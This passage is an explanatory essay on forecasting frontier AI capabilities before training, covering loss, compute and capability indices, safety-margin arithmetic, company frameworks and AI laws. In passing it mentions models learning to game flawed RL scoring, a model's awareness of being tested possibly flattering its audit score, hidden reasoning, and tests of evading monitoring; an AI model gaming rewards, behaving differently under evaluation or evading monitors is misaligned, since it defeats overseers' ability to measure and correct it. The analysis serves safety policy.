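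Kaplan does offer evidence against one substitute, total training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, announced this on the same day. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan concludes that total training compute is a much worse guide to ability than loss is. A developer knows its planned compute before a run starts, so this removes one of the simplest early signals, at least for comparing models built with different methods.

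Other evidence suggests that early forecasts can be of some use. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) reports that a simple power law relates the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of training tokens to model size stays fixed. That result concerns pre-training, so it doesn't show how well anyone can forecast the gains from RL.

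Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to RL. On LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks this trend down by company. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each trend was close to a straight line before and after the change. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, caused both changes.

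If that is right, a forecaster could have done reasonably well by extending either line, except at the break. That exception is serious because anyone who extended OpenAI's old line in early 2024 would have underestimated its next models, the ones whose abilities had changed most. But Anthropic's break came more than a year after OpenAI's, so a forecaster who understood the first could have anticipated the second. The record supports using wide error bars more than abandoning forecasts.

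### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

People who favor loss as a measure can reply to Kaplan's table. If post-training mostly elicits latent abilities, as OpenAI's Pachocki holds, then GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss because they had almost the same latent ability, and OpenAI drew out more of it in o3.

The reply explains the data but doesn't help much with forecasting. GPT-4o's loss was the same before and after OpenAI learned to train reasoning models, and nobody could have predicted from it that a model with that loss would later score 149. A developer can't know the most a base model could do without knowing the best post-training anyone will ever apply to it. It makes little practical difference whether RL created or uncovered the extra 22 points if nobody knew beforehand how large the gain would be.

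The reply does change how a developer should treat a low-loss model that tests poorly. If the ability is already there, a modest score after light post-training offers little reassurance, because someone may later elicit much more from the same weights. GPT-4.5 may be an example. Kaplan presents it as a weak model that a loss limit would have stopped for no good reason. Pachocki could answer that it was a strong base model whose abilities OpenAI had not yet fully drawn out. The published figures aren't enough to determine who is right.

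### Problems with a limit on loss

Kaplan's other objections apply to using loss as a limit and do not count against a developer using it privately to forecast its own models. The first is that developers could game such a limit. He invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Developers normally make the weight updates smaller towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, add a second training objective, train the model to generate text by a method that doesn't directly minimize next-token loss, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. According to 机器之心, he thinks any of these could make the loss look worse without weakening the model after RL.

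It would also cost the company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan argues that to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors could catch a lie more easily. This is a real advantage, but he may overstate it, because a company could also lower its score by testing with poor tools or few attempts, without making the product worse.

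Kaplan also worries that if only pre-training were limited, developers could apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper base models, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. He considers this more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, which are tasks with some way of scoring the model's attempts, and a mistake in the scoring can teach a model to get a high score instead of doing what its developers intended. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

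In support, he gives the misalignment scores of four recent Claude models from automated audits, where lower is better. They fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good score. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which is one of OpenAI's main reasons for wanting to limit them.

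However, Kaplan's objections apply fully only to a limit on loss alone, which is simpler than what Pachocki and OpenAI proposed.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan wants developers to track a capability index such as ECI after post-training and to test directly whether a model can evade monitoring. He also wants them to track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are in it. Outsiders can't run such tests without access to the model, so he relies on embedded evaluators, who are independent auditors working inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having embedded evaluators.

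Tests also take time, and a developer could be using a new model to build the next one before the results arrive. Kaplan therefore links his measures to a waiting period proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait longer, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that authorities could extend the wait considerably.

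Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company keeps to the 14 days. The rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Embedded evaluators could answer some of this criticism if they were free to report what they saw.

Waiting after training also doesn't address dangers that begin earlier, such as theft of the weights. In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, partly to improve the security of its weights. It had no model to test yet, so it had to base the decision on what it expected the model to be able to do.

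## The view that developers should act on forecasts with a safety margin

Anthropic's postponement is an example of the third view in practice. People who hold this view accept Kaplan's point that nobody can measure a model before it exists, and they expect any forecast to be uncertain, including one based on loss. But they think that if a forecast leaves a dangerous outcome plausible, the developer can prepare for it without knowing whether it will happen. The forecast can be inaccurate as long as the developer has correctly judged how large the error might be.

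Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made an early case for acting on immature methods, because he thought research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI's risks. He preferred rough commitments that companies adopt early and keep revising, as they do with their products. Many companies had already made if-then commitments, which promise particular safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. With a safety margin, the safeguards become due when a model *might* reach that level.

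### The arithmetic of a margin

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects its next model to score 40% on a difficult cyber range, and that the forecast has a standard error of 15 points. Experts have agreed that a model scoring 60% would be dangerous. The danger line is 20 points above the forecast, or 1.33 standard errors. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the model crosses the line is

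P = 1 − Φ((60 − 40) / 15) = 1 − Φ(1.33) ≈ 0.09,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed result falls below a point z standard errors above its mean. The developer's best guess is that the model will fall well short of the line, but there is still about a 9% chance that it won't.

The answer depends heavily on the standard error. The table's last two columns give the highest forecast at which the developer could leave its safeguards unchanged if it accepted a 5% or a 1% chance of crossing the threshold.

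| Standard error (points) | Chance of crossing if the forecast is 40% | Highest forecast at 5% risk | Highest forecast at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 44% | 37% |
| 15 | 9% | 35% | 25% |
| 20 | 16% | 27% | 13% |
| 25 | 21% | 19% | 2% |

The standard error combines several uncertainties and, if they are independent, equals the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 10 points for the base model, 10 for the gain from post-training and 5 for the tools that people will use give √(100 + 100 + 25), or 15 points. If the developer is trying a new RL method and the error for post-training is 20 points, the total rises to about 23 and the chance of crossing the danger line rises to 19%. Leaving out a gain is worse. If post-training adds 10 points that the forecaster didn't count, the real expectation is 50%, and the chance of crossing is 25% even with the original error. The danger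 line is also uncertain, because companies define their thresholds in words and someone has to translate them into a score. A standard error of 10 points on the line would raise the original 9% to about 13%.

The normal distribution may also understate the chance of a big surprise. With a heavier-tailed distribution on the same scale (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the 9% rises modestly, to about 14%. The increase is proportionally much larger for a model with a forecast of 15%, three standard errors below the line, whose chance of crossing rises from about 0.1% to about 3%. Sudden advances, such as the arrival of reasoning models, are a reason to take the heavier tails seriously, especially for models that look very safe.

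Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let K be the burden of preparing, H the harm if a dangerous model arrives and the developer hasn't prepared, and P the chance that such a model arrives. If preparation would prevent all of the harm, it is worthwhile when P·H is greater than K, or equivalently when P is greater than K/H. If H is 20 times K, the developer should prepare whenever P exceeds 5%. It should therefore act at 9%, even though the preparation will turn out to be unnecessary in about 91 cases out of 100.

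A costlier response is justified only by a higher chance of harm. If upgrading security costs 1 unit, postponing the run costs 5 and the harm is 20, the developer should upgrade above 5% and postpone above 25%. At 9% it should upgrade but not postpone. Nobody can put reliable numbers on the harm from a stolen or uncontrolled frontier model, so these ratios are more useful for ranking responses than for setting the exact probability at which to act. Leaving the choice to the developer is also a problem, because if it pays the full cost of an upgrade but would suffer only a quarter of the harm, its own interest is to wait until the chance reaches 20%.

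### Testing intervals in company frameworks

Margins matter during training too, because a model can cross a dangerous capability threshold between two tests. The first company frameworks therefore set testing intervals by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for them at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

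Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score rises by 30 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. It would gain about 9 points from a doubling, 18 from a fourfold increase and 23 from a sixfold one. If a checkpoint scores 40% and the danger line is 60%, a developer testing at every doubling would see about 49% and then 58%, and could stop there. A developer testing at sixfold intervals would next see 63%, after the model had crossed the line. To stop in time, that developer would have to treat any score above 37% as an alarm, and would need a lower threshold to allow for measurement error. Testing at sixfold intervals does take fewer rounds, two over a hundredfold increase in effective compute instead of six. Both schedules assume that effective compute tracks ability well enough to determine when to test.

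Later versions rely less on fixed multiples. OpenAI dropped its interval in the 2025 framework and now relies on safety reviews before internal use and before release. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision introduced alert thresholds, test scores set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. These thresholds still provide a margin, but the company decides its size.

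Anthropic now publishes periodic risk assessments. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both released and unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. The report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities or propensities could change suddenly with scale. Testing at intervals gives poor protection against such a change, since the last score before the jump would look reassuring.

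### How much scaling a forecast permits

A developer can work backwards from a capability threshold and ask how much more compute it can use before a model might cross it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies to adapt, is built around this question.

The template begins with tests that are easy to run. A company whose models are behind the frontier picks ordinary benchmarks of general ability, biology, cyber and AI research, and sets limits well below the scores of the best models of early 2024. It fits scaling laws to its own models' results to estimate how much training compute a future model would need to exceed those limits. The chief executive gets periodic forecasts, and an outside auditor gets the estimates every three to six months.

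Stricter rules apply once a model exceeds any of the limits. Before scaling up a leading model, the company must write a safety case, an argument that the next increase will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. The safety case draws on test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's work, and a third party must approve it. The company repeats the full tests for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and at least every six months, because better post-training can change what a model can do. If the company can't confirm that its security is adequate within four weeks of starting the tests, it halts frontier development until it can.

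METR also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must act as if a model has a dangerous ability unless it can show with reasonably strong evidence, allowing for a safety margin, that the model lacks it. The evidence should show that the model fails tasks anyone with the ability could do, even after a serious effort to elicit the ability, including the kind of fine-tuning that someone who stole the weights might try.

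A safety margin reduces the amount of compute a company can use. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's models have scored 10%, 20% and 30% on a cyber test, each with four times the compute of the one before. If the trend continues, the score will reach a danger line of 60% after three more fourfold increases, or at 64 times the latest model's compute. But if the forecast has a standard error of 15 points and the company accepts only a 5% chance of crossing the line, it has to stop scaling when the forecast score reaches about 35%, at about twice the latest model's compute. If better forecasting methods reduced the standard error to 5 points, the company could use about 20 times the latest model's compute. So a company that wants to scale quickly has a reason to improve its forecasts.

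The template does not settle how a leading company should do this. METR warns that the stricter part may be inadequate for developers of the most advanced models, and the template leaves many thresholds blank. For cyber, it requires only that the company study whether the model could do catastrophic damage out of proportion to its value for defense before training more capable models or releasing the current one widely. If it could, the company should consider tighter security, model safeguards or a limited release.

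### Planning as though every model might cross

By late 2025, OpenAI's cyber scores were rising too fast for this kind of calculation to be very useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives success rates on capture-the-flag exercises of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A straight line through those two points rises by about 16 points a month and reaches 100% about six weeks later. After that, developers could learn little from the exercises about the next model except that it would probably solve them all.

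OpenAI responded in December 2025 by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, the level below "Critical" in its framework. A model qualifies as High if it can develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This approach meant OpenAI no longer had to guess which model would qualify first.

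The precautions were practical enough to apply every time. They included training models to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitoring use, restricting access and hiring outside experts to attack the safeguards. OpenAI also planned to give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities. None of this required the company to slow or stop training, and a measure that did would have been much harder to adopt as a standing rule.

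OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the critical level when it paused some work on Astra in August 2026, although by then it had a model to test. Nairametrics' *OpenAI flags critical cybersecurity risk in AI model* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had reached its conclusion only "last night", after results from "the past few days". Help Net Security notes that this judgment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as critical. The company had already begun tightening security during Astra's development, for example by isolating test environments and better protecting the weights. But it still needed to pause, which means that its preparations were not complete when the results came in. If OpenAI had forecast a modest chance of critical capability a few months earlier, that could have justified finishing them sooner.

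### What the law requires, and when

Developers that set their own safety margins may choose ones that serve their interests, so it matters which of their decisions the law covers. The European Union's AI Act applies earliest in development. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Developers plan their compute well ahead, so this duty can arise before training starts.

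The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and to justify the forecast. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. During development, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

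The code requires companies to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must allow for gains in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that missed some of what it can do, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A company with a record of underestimating its models should therefore use a wider margin. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies with the same evidence could reach different decisions.

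California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, but most of the duties apply later. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. SB 53 does not require anyone to forecast what a planned training run will produce.

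New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company followed its own forecasting procedure, but the models may have been in use for months before the audit.

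In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order as an incremental move towards a greater role for government, but he also wanted binding rules. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the deployment of a model that failed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the companies covered would also publish a risk report at least every six months. The threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

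Amodei writes in the same essay that he did not ask for such rules earlier because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He says a law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He says he changed his mind about regulation because the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview proved the danger real. His June proposal still centered on models that already exist.

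### Assessing risk when training starts

Five months later, Amodei (2026) proposed an earlier first check in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which puts risk assessment first among five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News, this principle would require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it starts training the model, when it starts using it internally, and before release. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that the assessment would cover safety, alignment and security.

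Other parts of the plan would help enforce the assessment. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could stop internal training as well as release if the risk to society was unacceptable. They could also block training when a model's capabilities passed certain levels without matching improvements in safeguards. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that auditors would use simulated cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its weights. This test needs no forecast, since auditors can run it before the new model exists.

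At the start of training there is no finished model to assess, so the company would have to rely on a forecast, and regulators would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose the company submits the 40% forecast from the earlier example. A regulator who blocks only runs that will probably produce a dangerous model would approve this one, but a regulator who wants the risk kept below 5% would require more safeguards first.

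Anthropic's own delay suggests what such a decision might involve. The company planned to spend the time between the original November start and January on alignment work and on securing its weights. Mynavi News reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to this kind of work, that more than 100 others were to follow, and that the company had begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training. It was also reviewing its RL environments and pre-training data. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate in January.

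Delaying a training run sets a developer back, but outsiders can't easily judge how far. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. However, small-scale research continued during the delay, so Anthropic could keep improving its methods, and the run that starts in January may produce a stronger model than the November run would have.

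Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the decision. The delay therefore looks like a general precaution based on where the company's models were heading. It doesn't show that Anthropic calculated the chance of crossing a threshold and found it too high. Deutscher reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each capability threshold.

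### Margins that always trigger

A margin wide enough to be safe may require action on every new model. In the table above, a developer with a standard error of 25 points and a 1% tolerance has to act on any forecast above 2%. A rule that requires action every time doesn't help distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones, and staff may start to treat it as a formality.

How serious this is depends on what the alarm requires the developer to do. OpenAI's December 2025 rule triggers for every model by design, which works because the company needs good monitoring and access controls anyway. The same goes for protecting weights. But if the required response is to stop training, a rule that always triggers amounts to a ban.

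Some critics would accept that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They expect model-by-model approval to fail and worry that it would let companies continue dangerously with official approval. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, also considers a slowdown insufficient. Their objection is strongest for abilities that could cause irreversible harm, where H is so large that even a small chance of crossing the threshold is unacceptable.

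Defenders of a margin can answer that a developer can make part of the decision during the run. It can begin with strong security in place, set a point at which to stop and review, and update the forecast as checkpoints improve. If the forecast stays at 40% while the standard error falls from 25 points to 15, the chance of crossing falls from 21% to 9%. If the forecast instead rises to 50% with the same fall in standard error, the chance rises to 25%, and the developer has a reason to stop. This works only if the developer is willing to abandon a run it has already spent a great deal on.

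A safety margin is harder to apply to an ability that nobody is testing for. Setting one requires a score, a danger line and an estimate of the error, and Pachocki expects abilities at the next levels of loss for which OpenAI may have none of these. A margin on a hacking benchmark doesn't protect against an unexpected ability in another area. Developers can still take precautions that don't depend on the particular ability, such as securing weights, limiting what a model can reach during training, and delaying its use until people have studied it. A forecast of a large general improvement is enough to justify those steps, but not to determine when they are sufficient.

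### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

A company can also shrink its margin without changing its forecast by claiming more precision. If it reports a standard error of 10 points when its honest estimate is 15, the calculated chance of crossing in the example drops from 9% to 2%. Outsiders who see only the conclusion cannot detect this.

Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could define them so that an unwilling company couldn't game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and actually use another. He wants independent audits, and asks who would decide whether an assessment is good enough. He thinks embedded evaluators are a partial answer, but says companies promised them full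 employee-like access and have not given it.

An evaluator could check a company's forecasts more easily if the company submitted them, with standard errors, before each run. Counting only the models that cross a danger line would be a slow way to catch a bad forecaster. If a company reports a 9% chance for each of five models and the true chance is 30%, there is still a 17% probability that none of them crosses. The evaluator would learn more by comparing the predicted scores with the actual ones. When the stated standard error is right, about 68% of results fall within one standard error of the forecast. If a company claims an error of 10 points and the real one is 25, only about 31% of results fall within the claimed error. Forecasts of different scores for the same model tend to be wrong in the same direction, so an evaluator would still need results from several runs.

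The legal standard for intervening also matters. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, also quoted by Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block models that did not pose imminent catastrophic harm. A 9% chance that a model will be dangerous next year would hardly meet that standard. Bullock likes Amodei's essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation. If he is right, regulators may never get the power to act on uncertain forecasts, and companies will continue to set their own safety margins.

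Tech Trenches raises the same problem about Anthropic's delay, since no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. But the blog found independent support in Anthropic's October 26 stock-market filing, where the company told investors it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights better. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the author believes the company did move the date. The filing can't show whether the extra weeks were enough, and Anthropic will make that judgment itself in January.

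## How far training compute predicts capability

A developer that has to judge a training run before it starts, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next model, has few firm numbers. Training compute is the firmest, because the developer chooses it. Studies of thousands of public models suggest that, for some skills, the best performance achieved with a given amount of compute has stayed fairly stable over time. For others, notably mathematics, it has risen so fast that a forecast from compute alone would soon have been badly wrong.

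Engineers can estimate training compute, C, in two ways. The first uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The second uses the number of chips, their speed, and how long they run. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor who can see the data center can use the second method to check a result from the first.

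### Why regulators chose compute

Governments adopted compute thresholds in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California now uses. The European Union chose 10²⁵. Neither figure was based on evidence that models become dangerous at that level. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the European threshold was just below the strongest model of the time and the American threshold was well above it.

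Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that more compute generally brings more capability, and so more potential for harm. Compute is also easy to quantify, known to the developer before training, and verifiable by outsiders at low cost. They wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter for models that deserve closer study, and to base safeguard requirements on capability tests.

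Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before, and developers were finding ways to improve models without bigger training runs. She therefore thought fixed compute thresholds would miss dangerous models, and preferred thresholds that change over time and include other measures of risk.

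Both papers appeared before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and before the larger studies of compute and scores. The two sides agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy but disagreed about whether it is good enough for a first filter. That depends on how often a model trained with modest compute is among the most capable.

### Separating compute from the recipe

A scaling law normally describes a single training recipe, so it can't show whether 10²⁵ FLOP will produce as capable a model at one company as at another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compares recipes without training new models. It uses the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Each family, such as Meta's Llama 2, is a set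 of models of different sizes that share a recipe.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores overlap heavily. Ruan and his co-authors therefore first simplified the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One such sum, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brought this to about 97%.

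They then related the factors to compute and to harder tasks:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

task score = σ(β·S + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

S is a model's position on the factors. Each family has its own θ and ν, and θ is the rate at which the family's recipe converts compute into ability. β and α vary by task but are the same for every family. The function σ is S-shaped, so scores stay low at first, then rise quickly and level off near the top.

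The effect of compute on capability varied widely between model families. Tenfold more compute raised the general factor by 0.52 for Llama 2 but by only 0.13 for OPT, an older Meta family. If the OPT trend continued beyond its largest model, an OPT model would need about 120 times as much compute to match a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ FLOP. Within a family, however, each tenfold increase in compute raised the general factor by roughly the same amount.

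The S-curve determines how much a gain in ability changes a score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tenfold more compute adds 2 to the quantity inside σ for an efficient family. If a model in that family scores 2% on a hard task, successors that each use ten times the compute of the one before would score about 12%, 50% and 88%. In a family that gains a quarter as much from the same increase in compute, the successor to a 12% model would score only 18%. A forecaster who knew the compute but not the family could be wrong by more than 30 percentage points.

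Ruan and colleagues used the method to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from a curve fitted to weaker models. But they placed GPT-4 on that curve using its own scores on simpler benchmarks, which aren't available before a model exists. To forecast a planned model's performance, a developer also needs to know θ. It can estimate θ from smaller models if it keeps the same recipe, but a new recipe may have a different θ.

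### The best score a compute budget can buy

Capability also varies with post-training, since many developers may fine-tune the same base model with very different results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated the highest score that developers can realistically reach from a given amount of pre-training compute with the post-training methods of the time. This estimate is more useful than the average score to a safety forecaster, who worries that someone will get the most out of a model.

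They used about 5,000 existing results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. They also ran the same tests on about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and early 2026 that the leaderboard had not covered. The six benchmarks, and the scores they estimate a developer could reach with 10²⁴ FLOP, are as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
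|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of academic subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

The very highest score at each level of compute would be a poor guide, because a single freak result could determine it. They instead estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that compute exceed. Their curve has the form

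q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. An algorithm chose the constants by penalizing errors unequally. A model one point above the curve counted 49 times as much as a model one point below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the models remain above it.

Zhang, Jin and their co-authors tested whether a curve fitted to older models would hold for newer ones. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each, and checked each period's curve against the next period's models. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so at most about 4% beat the curve instead of 2%. Too many new models beat the curve on MATH Level 5 and,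 to a lesser extent, IFEval, particularly in the first comparison.

Accounting for compute improved the forecast modestly. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The comparisons covered only the range of compute that both periods had in common. They show that the relationship lasted from one quarter to the next, but they don't test it at scales nobody has tried, which is usually what a frontier developer wants to know about.

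The newly tested models allow a check over a longer period, since some appeared up to a year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The old curves still lay above the best results on most benchmarks. Mathematics was again the main exception, where the improvement came mostly from models trained with a lot of compute.

In a separate analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size, even on 20 trillion tokens, would take only about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below either legal threshold. Some of the gain could come from test questions leaking into training data. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether models released after a 2025 mathematics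 competition did better on its problems than their scores on an older test would predict. They found no clear sign of leakage in 90 models, though the check could have missed a modest effect.

The benchmarks may differ because post-training had more room to improve some scores than others. Base models already scored close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Compute therefore seems to predict skills more reliably when they come mostly from pre-training. Where post-training contributes a lot, a new method can raise the limit without any change in pre-training compute.

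Hacking ability is probably closer to mathematics in this respect. It requires long chains of reasoning, and an exploit, like an answer to a mathematics problem, is easy to check, which suits RL. But none of the six benchmarks tests hacking, so this is an inference. The data also come mostly from open models weaker than the frontier. When Zhang, Jin and their co-authors fitted curves to frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the simple S-shape did about as well as a more flexible one. Epoch AI finds that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP score near chance on that benchmark. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

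### Better algorithms and data

Effective compute accounts for better methods by multiplying the actual compute by an efficiency factor. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this factor from more than 200 measurements of text prediction between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months. Across the confidence interval, that time ranges from about 17 months to almost four years.

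That is a wide range for anyone setting a threshold, and the true uncertainty may be greater. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better data rather than cleverer algorithms, and from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with model size.

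Innovations whose efficiency gains change with scale complicate forecasting because a single efficiency factor can't describe them. If a change makes training twice as efficient at 10²² FLOP and ten times as efficient at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer who measures it only in small trials will underestimate the large model's capabilities. Trials at several sizes can reveal the trend, but the developer still has to extrapolate it to the large model.

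Compute is still important. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60% to 95% of the historical gains to more compute and larger datasets, and the rest to new algorithms. But the paper measures how well models predict text, and its data end in 2023. It doesn't cover improvements in RL, which have since become much more important.

### Distillation and computation at the time of use

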